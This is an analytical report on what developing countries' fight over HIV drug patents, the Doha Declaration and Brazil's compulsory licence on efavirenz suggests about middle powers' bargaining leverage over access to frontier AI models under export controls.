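# What the access-to-medicines fight teaches middle powers about leverage over frontier AI

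## What were the two disputes about, and what counts as leverage?

From the late 1990s, developing countries contested the trade rules that kept cheap copies of patented medicines, above all HIV drugs, out of their reach. The large American and European drug companies opposed them, as did the governments that backed those companies. The developing countries won a formal declaration from the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the rules of trade between states, and prices fell steeply. There is now a dispute over the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems that has some of the same features. A few firms in the United States and China build these systems, the two governments can decide which foreigners may use them, and other countries must accept the terms or find a way to change them.

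### Drug patents and the price of HIV treatment

A patent gives its owner the legal right, for a limited time, to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. In return, the applicant has to publish a description clear enough for a skilled person to carry out the invention. A chemist in Mumbai can therefore study a new drug years before the law allows the sale of a rival's copy, called a generic.

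For most of the twentieth century, governments chose whether to grant patents on medicines, and many refused. ’t Hoen (2009) reports in *The Global Politics of Pharmaceutical Monopoly Power* that in 1986, 49 of the 98 members of the Paris Convention, an international treaty on patents, excluded drug products from patent protection. Among rich countries, Switzerland did so until 1977, Italy and Sweden until 1978, and Spain until 1992.

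The Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS), which took effect with the WTO in 1995, ended that freedom. The WTO's *TRIPS and pharmaceutical patents* (2006) explains that members must offer patents in every field of technology, including medicines, for at least 20 years from the filing date. Rich countries had one year to comply. Developing countries had until 2000, or until 2005 if they did not yet grant patents on drug products. The poorest had until 2006, a deadline that WTO members later moved to 2016 for medicines and have since extended again. India used its full ten years, so Indian companies could still legally copy new drugs at the height of the AIDS crisis.

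TRIPS also left governments some ways around patents, known as TRIPS flexibilities. The most important is the compulsory licence, a government's permission to make or import a patented product without the owner's consent, in return for payment to the owner. Applicants must normally first ask the owner for a licence on reasonable commercial terms, though this step isn't required in a national emergency or for public non-commercial use. Goods made under a compulsory licence must go mainly to the home market, which makes it harder for countries with no drug factories to import them. In 2001 the WTO's Doha Declaration confirmed that governments could use these powers to protect public health.

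HIV made all this urgent. From late 1996, combinations of three antiretroviral drugs turned AIDS from a fatal disease into a chronic one for patients in rich countries. Elsewhere the drugs cost so much that UN agencies, academics and major donors opposed funding treatment at all and wanted the money spent on prevention, according to *The first decade of antiretroviral therapy in Africa*.

The price usually given for the drugs, $10,000 or more per patient per year, is accurate, but it is closer to a list price than to what every poor country paid. Baker (2020), in *Access to Medicines Activism*, gives the originator companies' price as $10,439. In February 2001 Cipla, an Indian generic maker, offered a three-drug treatment for $350, about 3 percent of that. ’t Hoen puts the originators' price at $10,000 to $15,000, but notes that their best offer to African governments had already fallen to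 about $1,000. ’t Hoen also reports that Cipla's $350 price was for the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, and that governments were to pay $600. Prices also varied widely between countries. *Medicines and vaccines for the world's poorest* lists a year's treatment in May 2001 at $12,569 in Haiti and $1,416 in Brazil, which made some of the drugs itself.

Baker estimates that well under 0.1 percent of people with HIV in low- and middle-income countries were getting treatment. Cheap generics alone did not solve the problem. The median price had fallen to about $90 by 2007, but *Factors influencing global antiretroviral procurement prices* notes that many low-income countries still could not afford it.

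### How frontier AI reaches a foreign user

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Familiar American model families include Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. A developer trains a model by adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model gives useful output. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model, while everyone else needs somebody's permission to use it.

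Most foreign users have hosted access, which means the model's weights stay on the provider's computers and users send requests over the internet and get answers back. The provider can cut off access at any time, and its government can force it to, as users of two Anthropic models found in June 2026. A clinic that has stocked generic pills can keep using them after a supplier pulls out, but a company that relies on a hosted model can no longer use it once access ends.

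An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced one called Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, or learned numbers. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, far more than the memory of any single chip. The model is free, but running it requires a whole rack of expensive hardware.

That hardware is compute, meaning the advanced chips and data centres that developers need to train models and that anyone needs to run them. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, put the combined American and Chinese share of the computing power behind frontier systems at about 90 percent. They also report that the cost of keeping up with the leaders multiplies by between 2 and 3.5 each year. At that rate, a finance ministry budgeting today to match the leaders in 2029 would need to plan for between 8 and 43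 times today's cost.

An export control requires a government licence before foreigners can obtain certain goods, software or technology. The United States tightened its controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China in October 2022. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration extended controls to the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, but the Trump administration rescinded that rule before its main requirements took effect. The June 2026 order went further, covering a model running on the provider's own computers.

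The two disputes differ most in whether the supplier is free to sell. The drug companies were willing to sell, and the quarrel was over the price and who else could sell. Under an export control, the supplier needs a government's permission. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, observes that a country with a near-monopoly over refining exercises its power through export licences rather than price. The same applies to AI models. If the Commerce Department refuses a licence, the provider cannot sell a subscription to a foreign bank, even if the bank offers to pay double. The bargain is then with a government that has security worries and may not care much about lost sales.

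### What counts as leverage

*Reframing the issue* (Odell, 2006) describes the developing countries that won the Doha Declaration as a coalition "lacking obvious power". They must have had some less obvious power, and negotiation theory offers a way to look for it.

The central idea is the outside option, which is what a party can do if no deal is reached. Negotiation manuals call it the BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". *BATNAs in Negotiation* (Sebenius, 2017) explains that a deal is possible only if each side prefers it to its own alternative, so the two alternatives set the range within which any agreement must fall. A party gains leverage by improving its own alternative or by making the other side's worse.

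The HIV prices show how this works. Suppose a health ministry can pay at most *v* per patient per year, a generic costs *s*, and the ministry expects retaliation for buying it, through trade sanctions or a lawsuit, to cost *r* per patient. The ministry will refuse any price from the originator above the lower of *v* and *s* + *r*. Before Cipla's offer, there was effectively no generic to buy, so the only limit on the price was what the ministry could pay. If that was a few hundred dollars, there was no deal, and the company lost very little because these patients had never been its customers. Baker makes the same point from the company's side, arguing that in a very unequal country, a company could earn more by selling at a high price to the rich few than at a low price to everybody.

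Cipla's price for governments was $600. If the ministry can find the money and has no retaliation to fear, it should turn down the originators' $1,000 offer. If it expects sanctions that cost $1,000 per patient, the generic effectively costs $1,600, and the originators' offer becomes attractive again. (The sanctions figure is invented; the two prices are ’t Hoen's.) Much of the fight over patent law was about *r*.

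A country can try to shift these numbers in four ways: making a substitute, withholding an input the other side needs, closing its market or setting conditions for entry, and shaming the other side.

Making a substitute is usually the most direct way for a country to improve its own alternative to a deal. Sebenius cites the takeover lawyer Martin Lipton, who estimated that bringing in another bidder early improved the price by about 50 percent, compared with 1 or 2 percent for better haggling at the end. In the access-to-medicines fight, Cipla was the competing supplier. For AI, the possible substitutes are open-weight models and models a country trains itself, and either helps only to the extent that it can do the work of the model it replaces.

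Withholding an input makes the other side's alternative worse. It requires a chokepoint, a supply that others need and cannot soon replace. The term comes from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who studied how states at the hubs of global networks cut rivals off. Developing countries had few chokepoints in the HIV dispute, but some of the countries that now depend on American models have them because they supply the chip industry. The threat to withhold weakens with use, however. Woodward and Rogoyski give the example of satellite navigation, where Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems merely because Washington might deny them GPS, even though Europe was an ally.

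A government also has leverage because it can restrict access to its market. The United States used this leverage to get TRIPS. In 1992 it suspended tariff preferences for Indian pharmaceuticals, which by ’t Hoen's account cost India $60 million in exports and softened India's position in the negotiations. A government can also keep its market open but set conditions for entry, such as safety tests or disclosure. How much leverage those conditions provide depends on the sales at stake and on how cheaply the seller can comply in that market without changing what it does elsewhere.

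Shaming is another source of leverage, and it needs neither a factory nor a large market. In 1998 some 40 drug companies and their trade association sued the South African government over a law meant to make medicines cheaper. The public outcry was so damaging that they dropped the case in April 2001, and Forman (2008) argues in *“Rights” and wrongs* that it transformed the world's approach to AIDS treatment in sub-Saharan Africa. Shaming makes it harder to say no, but only for a target with an audience it cares about. Vice-President Al Gore was such a target when AIDS activists confronted him at his presidential campaign rallies. Substitutes made shaming more effective, because once Cipla had named its price, it was much harder to maintain that treatment simply cost $10,000.

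Sebenius cautions that many negotiators cannot really walk away, because they will still be tied to each other afterwards. He suggests they ask what the full consequences of a "no" would be for both sides. This matters for AI because a country that relies on the United States for its defence as well as its software has to consider how a refusal would affect each.

### Who is shut out

Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what a "middle power" is, but work on AI uses the term more narrowly. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) applies it to jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but have some sway, through their markets, regional influence or rules, over how others deploy AI models. Each has to govern products from companies that "it cannot license or tax". France and Canada are borderline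 cases, because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models there, but on outside estimates neither has used the 10²⁶ operations that the paper takes as the frontier. Supplies also matter in bargaining, so in this report a middle power is a country or bloc that hosts no frontier AI developer but has a market, supplies, rules or diplomatic weight that matter to countries or blocs that do.

That definition groups together countries that were opponents over medicines but are all outsiders in frontier AI. Brazil, India, South Africa and Thailand led the fight for cheaper medicines, while the European Union, Japan and Switzerland sided with the patent holders. Public Eye's *Patents and access to medicines* describes how Switzerland, home to some of the largest drug companies, pressed for stronger patent protection abroad. In 1998, the European Commission joined the United States in urging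 South Africa to repeal its medicines law, and the Commission's trade department wrote that "no priority should be given to health over intellectual property considerations".

In some respects this makes the excluded side stronger than it was in 2001. It has far more money, the European market, and firms that chipmakers depend on. But shaming looks like a weaker source of leverage. Millions of people were then dying of a disease that a known pill could treat, and a German insurer losing its coding assistant seems unlikely to provoke similar protests.

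The rich members can also hope for a separate deal. The American rule of January 2025 gave eighteen close allies preferential access and capped the computing power that most other countries could import. Some of the loudest complaints came from allies in the capped group.

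## How did developing countries win the Doha Declaration on medicines patents?

The medicines dispute also involved an offer of separate deals. In October 2001 the United States offered concessions to the poorest countries and to sub-Saharan Africa that would have given Brazil and India nothing. The dispute had started four years earlier with a South African law.

### The cases against South Africa and Brazil

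In 1997 South Africa passed the Medicines and Related Substances Control Amendment Act. According to *TRIPS, Pharmaceutical Patents and Access to Essential Medicines* (’t Hoen, 2003), the Act provided for generic substitution once a patent had expired, open pricing, and parallel imports. Parallel importing means buying the patented product itself, not a copy, in a country where it sells for less and bringing it home without asking the patent owner.

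In their lawsuit of February 1998, the drug companies alleged that the Act broke both TRIPS and the South African constitution. The US government withheld trade benefits and threatened sanctions to get the law repealed, until AIDS activists made the policy an embarrassment for Al Gore. At the end of 1999, President Clinton announced at the WTO's ministerial conference in Seattle that American trade policy on patents would now take account of health. In May 2000 he signed an executive order supporting compulsory licences for HIV drugs in sub-Saharan Africa.

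So when the case came to court in March 2001, the companies no longer had their home governments' support, and the European Parliament was telling them to withdraw. The section of the Act that they most objected to also turned out to follow a draft from the World Intellectual Property Organization, the UN agency for patents and copyright, which made it awkward to argue that the section broke international law. They dropped the case in April, without conditions. ’t Hoen lists the companies' weak legal position as one cause, although the withdrawal is usually credited to public outrage alone.

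The United States was also putting pressure on Brazil. Since the mid-1990s Brazil had offered HIV treatment to everyone who needed it, partly by making the drugs itself. AIDS deaths fell by more than half between 1996 and 1999, and 105,000 people were receiving treatment in 2001. In February 2001 the United States took Brazil to the WTO's dispute settlement body over Article 68 of the Brazilian patent law. Article 68 subjected patent owners to compulsory licensing if they did not manufacture in Brazil within three years, unless they could show that local production was uneconomic or otherwise unreasonable to require. The United States argued that this discriminated against American patent owners. Brazil replied that the Paris Convention, parts of which TRIPS incorporates, allows compulsory licences when an owner fails to work a patent.

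The complaint concerned Article 68, which covered all patented products, not just AIDS drugs. But Brazil was using the threat of compulsory licences in its price talks with drug companies, and campaigners treated the complaint as an attack on Brazil's AIDS programme. The United States withdrew the complaint on 25 June 2001, and no WTO panel ever ruled on whether a country may insist on local manufacture.

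### The African Group takes the issue to the WTO

In April 2001, the month the drug companies dropped their lawsuit in South Africa, Zimbabwe was chairing the TRIPS Council, the WTO body that oversees the agreement, and proposed that it hold a special session on medicines. Common Dreams' *US Defends Drug Companies* (2001) links the two events, saying the African governments were "buoyed by that victory" when they asked for the meeting.

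On 20 June the Council discussed intellectual property as a health matter for the first time. The African Group, the bloc of African WTO members, asked for a moratorium on TRIPS disputes and a ministerial declaration that nothing in TRIPS should stop governments from protecting public health. Third World Network, a research and advocacy organisation based in Malaysia, reported that the United States took a hard line and the European Union talked of "flexibility". Norway was the most accommodating of the rich countries and asked governments to show restraint in bringing cases. Five days after the meeting, the United States dropped its complaint against Brazil.

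In September the African Group and nineteen other countries submitted a full draft. It covered compulsory licences, parallel imports, the protection of drug-test data, and exports to countries that could not make their own medicines. The United States, Japan, Switzerland, Australia and Canada submitted a rival draft, which stressed the value of patents for research and would have limited the flexibilities to emergencies.

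Then somebody began posting anthrax spores to American addresses. The letters killed five people and infected 17 others, according to *The Promise of Doha* by SECTION27, a South African public-interest law centre. One of the main treatments was ciprofloxacin, an antibiotic that the German company Bayer sold as Cipro under a patent running until 2003. The US government, worried about price and supply, suggested it might issue compulsory licences, and Canada was also ready to set the patent aside. Within days Bayer halved its price and guaranteed supply.

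Brazil accused the United States of "double standards". aidsmap's *US backs down on generics for S Africa* quotes Brazil's spokesperson, Jose Viana, as saying that the Americans had attacked the patent in their own national interest and asking why others could not do the same. The question was hard to answer when, according to Human Rights Watch (2001), AIDS was killing about 9,000 people a day, most of them in countries where the drugs were unavailable or unaffordable.

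The Geneva talks on a declaration still collapsed in the same week that Bayer and Washington came to terms. *Talks on TRIPS and Public Health break down* (Raghavan, 2001) reported "irreconcilable differences" between the developing countries and a small group led by the United States and Switzerland. But the anthrax episode made it harder for the United States to argue that threats to override patents would wreck medical research, because it had just made such a threat itself over five deaths.

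### What ministers agreed

On 27 October, Stuart Harbinson, who chaired the WTO's General Council, sent ministers a draft with two versions of the fourth paragraph, the most important one. The Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Tripstekst til ministererklæringen fra WTO-møtet i Doha* (2001) reproduces the draft. Comparing the draft with the WTO's *Declaration on the TRIPS Agreement and Public Health* (2001) shows what each side gave up.

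| Point at issue | Version developing countries backed | Version the United States backed | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of TRIPS on health measures | "Nothing in the TRIPS Agreement shall prevent" them | Members are "able to take measures necessary" | TRIPS "does not and should not prevent" them |
| Scope | "public health" | "public health crises" | "public health" |
| How to read TRIPS | It "shall be interpreted" to support health | No equivalent | It "can and should be interpreted" to support health |
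| Access | "ensure access to medicines for all" | "secure affordable access to medicines" | "promote access to medicines for all" |
| Disclaimer | None | The declaration "does not add to or diminish" rights and obligations | None |

The developing countries accepted weaker verbs but kept the scope they wanted. Most delegations had preferred their version as the basis for talks, and the compromise came mainly from bargaining between Brazil and the United States. Ministers adopted the compromise on 14 November. Lewis reported for the science news site SciDev.Net that the adoption followed an all-night session.

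Paragraph 5 contains the parts that a health ministry can use:

- Each member has "the freedom to determine the grounds" on which it grants compulsory licences.
- Each member can decide for itself what counts as a national emergency. HIV, tuberculosis and malaria can qualify, so a government fighting them can skip the prior request to the patent owner.
- Each member may set its own rules on parallel imports "without challenge". Those two words were not in the October draft.
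- TRIPS should be read in the light of its own objectives and principles.

Under Paragraph 7, the least-developed countries, the UN's poorest group, did not have to grant or enforce drug patents until 2016. Paragraph 6 postponed a solution for countries with no drug factories.

Ministers did not amend TRIPS, which already permitted compulsory licences and did not limit the grounds for them. The clearest legal change was the ten extra years in paragraph 7, which applied to only 30 WTO members, together home to about a tenth of the world's population.

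’t Hoen reads paragraph 4 as allowing a country to override a patent whenever intellectual property rules are an obstacle to protecting health. That seems too strong, because ministers also reaffirmed their commitments under TRIPS, which include paying the patent owner. ’t Hoen is more convincing in noting that the Declaration omits a sentence some governments wanted, which would have confirmed that it altered nobody's rights. Because of that omission, a country defending its patent law before a WTO panel can cite the Declaration and the record of how members negotiated it.

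A formal interpretation of TRIPS, which three-quarters of WTO members can adopt, would have been a stronger instrument than the Declaration, but Morin and Gold (2010) note in *Consensus-Seeking, Distrust and Rhetorical Entrapment* that no country ever asked for a vote. The Declaration instead rests on the consensus of every member, including those most likely to sue. In 2018 a WTO panel gave the Declaration weight when it upheld Australia's plain-packaging law for tobacco, treating paragraph 5 as a later agreement among members on how to read TRIPS. The 2020 appeal ruling left the Declaration's exact legal status open.

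For a government considering a compulsory licence, the Declaration mainly lowered the risk of being sued, which is part of *r*, the expected cost of retaliation defined in the previous section. The risk was real. Odell's *Negotiating Trade* counts 81 WTO disputes against developing countries from 1995 through 2000, or 37 percent of the total, compared with 8 percent under the WTO's predecessor. The Declaration did much less about pressure outside the WTO, such as the withholding of trade benefits from South Africa. Generic manufacturers noticed this immediately and asked rich members to promise not to apply such pressure.

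### Reframing the issue and refusing to split

Odell and Susan Sell, another political scientist, wrote *Reframing the issue* to explain how the weaker side won. In a passage Morin and Gold quote, they argue that if the dominant powers' preferences had been enough to decide the outcome, "there would have been no WTO declaration at all", or only one that expressed sympathy and changed nothing.

Part of their answer is that the coalition changed what the argument was about. Supporters of TRIPS had presented patents as property and as the source of new drugs. In this view, copying a drug meant taking someone else's property. The coalition presented the same patents as an obstacle to treating a fatal disease. *A Needle in a Haystack*, a later paper on COVID-19 vaccines, adds that the coalition made this case partly in the language of human rights.

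Switzerland's trouble at Doha shows what reframing can do in a negotiation. When the Swiss objected to the phrase about access to medicines "for all", they had to defend a position in which some people got access and others did not. The phrase stayed in. Under the older framing, the Swiss delegate would have been discussing incentives for research, a respectable topic.

Forman writes that defenders of the older framing held that TRIPS allowed no limits on patents, that any limit would destroy medical innovation, that poverty rather than price kept drugs from the poor, and even that Africans could not manage the treatment schedules. The innovation claim was weak for the countries in question. Forman reports that Africa and the Indian subcontinent together accounted for 2.3 percent of global sales of patented drugs in 2005. Washington worried about the precedent, and in November 2001 the Office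 of the US Trade Representative (USTR) warned that a broad health exception would erode patents "from pharmaceuticals to medical software" and could subvert TRIPS as a whole.

Reframing also brought in allies that a trade ministry could not have recruited. In 1998 the World Health Organization (WHO) published a guide on applying TRIPS without unduly restricting access to drugs, despite attempts by the United States and several European countries to stop it. Oxfam, Médecins Sans Frontières and AIDS groups in Paris and the United States campaigned in the countries whose governments were resisting. The European Commission, which in 1998 had opposed giving health priority over patents, dropped its objections to compulsory licences for medicines in 2001, and at Doha the EU called itself an "honest broker". That left the United States with few firm supporters: Japan, Switzerland, Australia, Canada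 and South Korea.

Developing countries also won because their coalition held together when the United States tried to divide it. Washington made two offers that autumn, and both were in Harbinson's draft.

The United States made two offers. One was to give least-developed countries until 2016 to start protecting drug patents. The other was a five-year moratorium on WTO complaints against developing countries in sub-Saharan Africa over measures to improve access to patented drugs for HIV and other pandemics. The moratorium would have covered South Africa, which is too rich to count as least developed. Neither offer covered Brazil, India or Thailand. The African Group had itself asked in June for a moratorium on disputes, so the Americans were offering Africa a smaller version of its own demand that excluded other developing countries. Third World Network reported that observers saw a "divide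 and conquer" strategy.

Developing countries had reason to refuse the moratorium because it would expire, and accepting it would have come close to admitting that there was something to challenge. It also left out the countries that could make the drugs. A least-developed country with no patents and no factories needs a foreign supplier, and from 2005 India would also have to grant patents on new drugs. With India and Brazil exposed to lawsuits, an African government could have been free to buy generics but unable to find a supplier.

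There had been a similar trap at Seattle, where a working paper proposed compulsory licences for drugs on the WHO's list of essential medicines. The offer was narrower than it sounded. ’t Hoen found that only about 11 of the 306 listed products were under patent in certain countries. Medicines Law & Policy's *The Role of Activism in Shaping Law and Policies* (2025) adds that HIV drugs were not on the list in 1999, mainly because they cost too much. The proposal would therefore have excluded drugs whose high prices made compulsory licences necessary.

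In 2001 the coalition rejected the American offer of a moratorium but accepted the extension, which became paragraph 7. It would not take either one in place of the general declaration. That was harder than turning both down, because the poorest members could see a concession meant for them already in the draft and still had to hold out for language that Brazil and India needed more than they did. ’t Hoen reports that observers credited the developing countries with preparing thoroughly and acting as one bloc. A senior WTO official quoted in *Global IP Governance and African Coalitions* (2016) said, "It is a fact that the Africa Group made a difference."

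### Other explanations

A sceptic could say the developing countries won very little, since they already had these rights. *Patents and pills, power and procedure* argues that they lacked the power to revise TRIPS, so they tried to clarify the rules and affirm what they had secured in the original negotiations, and that this ended up reinforcing the global patent system. Balkan-Şahin goes further and treats the Declaration as a concession that made the WTO look legitimate and headed off resistance to TRIPS itself.

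The sceptics are largely right that the Declaration repeated existing law, but that doesn't explain why the other side fought it so hard. The United States and its allies spent months trying to limit the Declaration to crises and to add a sentence stating that it changed nothing. American drug companies asked USTR to reopen the negotiations even after ministers had agreed on the wording. They would have had no reason to do this if they thought the text merely restated the law. A right that a government is afraid to use is worth less than one it can use safely, and both sides seem to have understood that. The sceptics are more persuasive about what came afterwards. SECTION27 points out that sixteen years later even South Africa had still not issued a compulsory licence.

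The campaign groups' activities are well documented, but their influence is harder to measure. Much of the evidence comes from 't Hoen, who worked for Médecins Sans Frontières at the time and is not a neutral witness. In November 1999 three of the groups held a conference in Amsterdam for 350 people from 50 countries, and a delegation then took its recommendations to Seattle. There Médecins Sans Frontières used logistics staff with experience of war zones to get campaigners past the street protests to meet national delegations. The Amsterdam statement called for WTO work on compulsory licences, exports to countries without factories, and drug-test data. All three issues were in the African Group's draft of September 2001. The overlap doesn't prove influence, since anyone working on the problem would have met the same obstacles, but Odell also found that campaign groups privately gave delegations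 analysis and proposals.

Protest had its clearest effect on the American retreat over South Africa, where activists put pressure on a presidential candidate and the policy changed within months. Its effect is least clear in the last days at Doha, when Brazilian and American officials were negotiating the exact wording. Cipla's price offer also contributed to results that people credit to protest. *Four Lessons for Developing Countries from the Trade Negotiations* (Drahos, 2007) concludes that developing countries do better by working through networks than by relying on traditional coalitions. The 2001 campaign had features of both, so it doesn't show which mattered more.

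The most serious rival explanation comes from the political scientist Daniel Drezner. *Regime Proliferation and World Politics* (Drezner 2007) starts from the premise that neither the United States nor the EU wanted the Declaration, and that great powers unhappy with one international body usually turn to another. In November 2001 they could not risk that. After the attacks of 11 September, Washington wanted a new round of world trade talks, both to support a slowing economy and to show that terrorism had not stopped globalisation. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the US Federal Reserve, told the Senate on 20 September that a successful round would "answer terrorism". The Seattle conference had ended without a round, and Mike Moore, the WTO's director-general, had warned in July that another failure would condemn the organisation to "a long period of irrelevance". A former USTR official told Drezner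 that Robert Zoellick, the US Trade Representative, accepted the Declaration for exactly these reasons.

That testimony is hard to dismiss, and Odell and Sell's explanation is incomplete without it. But wanting a trade round does not explain why getting one depended on medicines, when developing countries also had grievances over textiles and farm subsidies. On the opening day at Doha, Moore said that medicines could be the deal-breaker. The issue had become that important because a large bloc insisted on it and, since the WTO decides by consensus, could block everything else.

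The dates also suggest that the 11 September attacks alone do not explain the declaration. The United States had already changed its policy on South Africa in 1999 and dropped the Brazil case in June 2001. Six weeks after the attacks, it was still offering only the extension and the moratorium. Drezner writes that American officials decided early on to make concessions over patents. If they did, USTR's public position did not reflect it, because USTR was still opposing a broad health exception in the month of the conference.

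The attacks made failing to reach a deal much worse for the United States, and the coalition could take advantage of this because it had not already settled for less. If the African members had accepted the moratorium in October, Zoellick could probably have got a trade round without conceding paragraph 4. Unity alone might not have been enough either, since a coalition that held out at a conference a year earlier might have got nothing. Drezner thinks the constraint on Washington was temporary. American negotiators were soon seeking stricter patent rules through bilateral trade agreements, where developing countries could not block them as a group.

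## Why did the threat to override a patent lower drug prices?

After Doha, a government that issued a compulsory licence had less reason to fear a complaint at the WTO. But a licence is only a permission, and it lowers the price if some factory can make the drug for less and the patent owner believes the government will buy from it. In the 2000s, the most important of these factories were in India.

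### How a compulsory licence works

Article 31 of the WTO's official TRIPS text sets out a procedure for overriding a patent and lets each government decide the grounds, which can include a high price, a shortage or the public interest. Semiconductors are the one technology with tighter limits. Governments may override a chip patent only for public non-commercial use or to correct a practice that a court or agency has found anti-competitive.

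Governments must judge each licence on its individual merits, so a health ministry that wants cheaper versions of patented pills has to take one case at a time. It usually starts by asking the patent owner for a licence, and must allow a reasonable time for an answer, though TRIPS doesn't say how long that is. A ministry buying pills for public clinics can skip the request, because this counts as public non-commercial use, and only has to inform the owner promptly. This is called a government use licence. Brazil, Thailand and Colombia all took this route, so none of them had to declare an emergency.

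The owner must receive "adequate remuneration", which takes into account the economic value of the licence. In practice this can be very little. South Centre's *Scope of Compulsory License and Government Use of Patented Medicines* (2025) lists royalties of 1.5 percent for Brazil's 2007 licence and 4 percent for Colombia's 2024 licence. The owner can challenge both the licence and the payment before a court or another independent authority. The owner can also keep selling its own product, because the licence cannot be exclusive.

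The rule that most licensed production must stay in the home market hardly mattered to a country importing from India, as long as the drug had no Indian patent. Brazil needed a licence to import the pills, but the Indian manufacturer could make and export them without one. If India had also granted a patent, it would have had to issue its own licence, and most of the output would have had to stay there.

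Baker's *Report on Compulsory Licensing Provisions in the National Patent Legislation* (2025) compares the laws of 15 countries, most of them middle-income. All 15 allow compulsory licences, but none uses all the freedom that TRIPS leaves. Baker concludes that, besides a workable law, a government needs a supplier, regulatory approval for the copy and the will to withstand political pressure.

### Where the copies came from

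India did not grant product patents on medicines until 2005, so its companies could supply drugs that were under patent in Brazil or the United States. The Scientist's *Pressure for cheaper AIDS drugs increases* reports that in February 2001 Cipla offered three HIV drugs patented by Western companies (stavudine, lamivudine and nevirapine), together priced at $350 a year for Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) and $600 for governments.

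Cipla at first wanted government purchases to have MSF's backing. In *AIDS Triple Therapy for Less than $1 a Day* (2001), MSF called this condition neither practical nor necessary. Two weeks later, Cipla had dropped it. According to MSF's *Progress Reported on Implementation of Offer for More Affordable Anti-AIDS Drug* (2001), governments of developing countries could now order directly from Cipla "without restrictions in time, geography or quantity". The lack of a quantity limit was important for bargaining. A low price for a few thousand patients would have embarrassed the drug companies, but a government with 100,000 patients can't bargain by threatening to switch to a supplier that will serve only 5,000.

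Brazil also had public drug factories, which usually get some of the credit for its low prices. Nunn, Fonseca and colleagues (2007), in *Evolution of Antiretroviral Drug Costs in Brazil*, report that the factories only turned active ingredients into pills and relied on India and China for most of those ingredients. Some of the generics they made cost two to four times what other developing countries paid. However, *Modeling HIV/AIDS Drug Price Determinants in Brazil* credits these imports with helping to create the international market for generic HIV drugs.

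The supply of older drugs from India continued after the country changed its law in 2005. Companies could get Indian patents only on inventions they had first applied to patent in 1995 or later, and efavirenz, an HIV drug sold by Merck, was older than that. But Dunn, ’t Hoen and colleagues (2026) warn in *TRIPS flexibilities help change policy and practice to increase access to medicines* that generic sources of new essential medicines could disappear, except where the patent owner agrees to license them or a government overrides the patent.

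### Brazil's threats, and one licence

From 2001 Brazil's health ministry repeatedly threatened to issue licences on HIV drugs, and for six years it accepted discounts instead, negotiating lower prices on five patented drugs. By 2005 the prices of several of them, including efavirenz and tenofovir, had fallen by more than half. Nunn and colleagues estimate that lower prices for patented drugs saved Brazil about $1.2 billion between 2001 and 2005. Their estimate assumes that prices would otherwise have stayed where they started, which probably overstates the policy's effect, since companies were also cutting prices in other countries.

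Differences between drugs are better evidence that the threats worked. Brazil did best where a generic was on its way. In May 2006 Cipla launched a generic version of tenofovir at $700 a year, and at about the same time the patent owner, Gilead, halved the price it charged Brazil. Brazil did less well with atazanavir, which had no generic approved by the WHO. Enfuvirtide, an injection for patients whom other treatments had failed, cost $17,301 a year, and the ministry had never used the threat of a compulsory licence to bargain over its price.

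The most obvious reason Brazil had gone so long without issuing a licence was fear of open conflict with the United States, according to the researcher Gaëlle Krikorian, quoted in Intellectual Property Watch's *Brazil Takes Steps To Import Cheaper AIDS Drug Under Trade Law*.

Brazil finally overrode a patent in a dispute over the price of efavirenz, Merck's HIV drug. It was paying $1.59 a pill, or $580 per patient per year, when it opened talks with Merck in November 2006. It asked for 65 cents a pill, the price Merck charged the Thai government. KFF Health News' *Brazilian Health Minister Says Country Will Purchase Generic Version of Merck Antiretroviral* reports that Merck first offered a 2 percent cut. In the last week, Merck offered a cut of about 30 percent, to a price that MSF's *AIDS drugs* puts at $400 a year. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva signed the compulsory licence on 4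 May 2007.

The generic was priced at $166 a year and was expected to treat 75,000 patients, according to Massarani (2007), writing for SciDev.Net. Three Indian companies, Aurobindo, Cipla and Ranbaxy, had the WHO certification that Brazil required. The health ministry expected to save $30 million in 2007 and nearly $237 million by 2012. Brazil was not ready to make the drug itself and was still importing it from India in September 2008, when the health minister announced that local production would begin, according to KFF Health News' *Brazil To Produce Generic Version of Merck’s Antiretroviral Efavirenz*.

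Merck said the licence sent "a chilling signal" to companies deciding whether to develop drugs for diseases of the developing world. This is the standard objection to compulsory licences, and the evidence on it is mixed. *Government use licenses in Thailand* (Yamabhai, Mohara and colleagues, 2011) cites some studies that predict less innovation. It also cites Chien, who studied six compulsory licences on drug patents in the United States and found no fall in inventive activity at the companies affected. A few licences in middle-income markets are a weak test either way, because companies earn most of their money elsewhere.

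### The highest price Merck could hold

Brazil's figures are good enough to put numbers on the bargaining. Let *s* again be the generic's yearly price per patient, now including the royalty, and let *N* be the number of patients. Let *R* be the total yearly cost the government expects from overriding the patent, which is the cost of setting up a new supply plus the harm from any retaliation multiplied by its probability.

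If the government buys from Merck at a price *p*, it pays *pN*. If it overrides the patent, it pays *sN* + *R*. It is better off staying with Merck as long as

*p* ≤ *s* + *R*/*N*

so the right-hand side is the highest price Merck can hold, provided Brazil can afford it. (*R*/*N* is the *r* of the earlier example, with set-up costs added.) The generic cost $166. A royalty of 1.5 percent on that price brings *s* to about $168. With 75,000 patients, the ceiling depends on *R* as follows.

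| Expected yearly cost of overriding (*R*) | Cost per patient (*R*/*N*) | Highest price Merck can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $168 |
| $5 million | $67 | $235 |
| $15 million | $200 | $368 |
| $31 million | $413 | $581 |
| Any amount, but no generic exists | Irrelevant | Whatever Brazil can pay |

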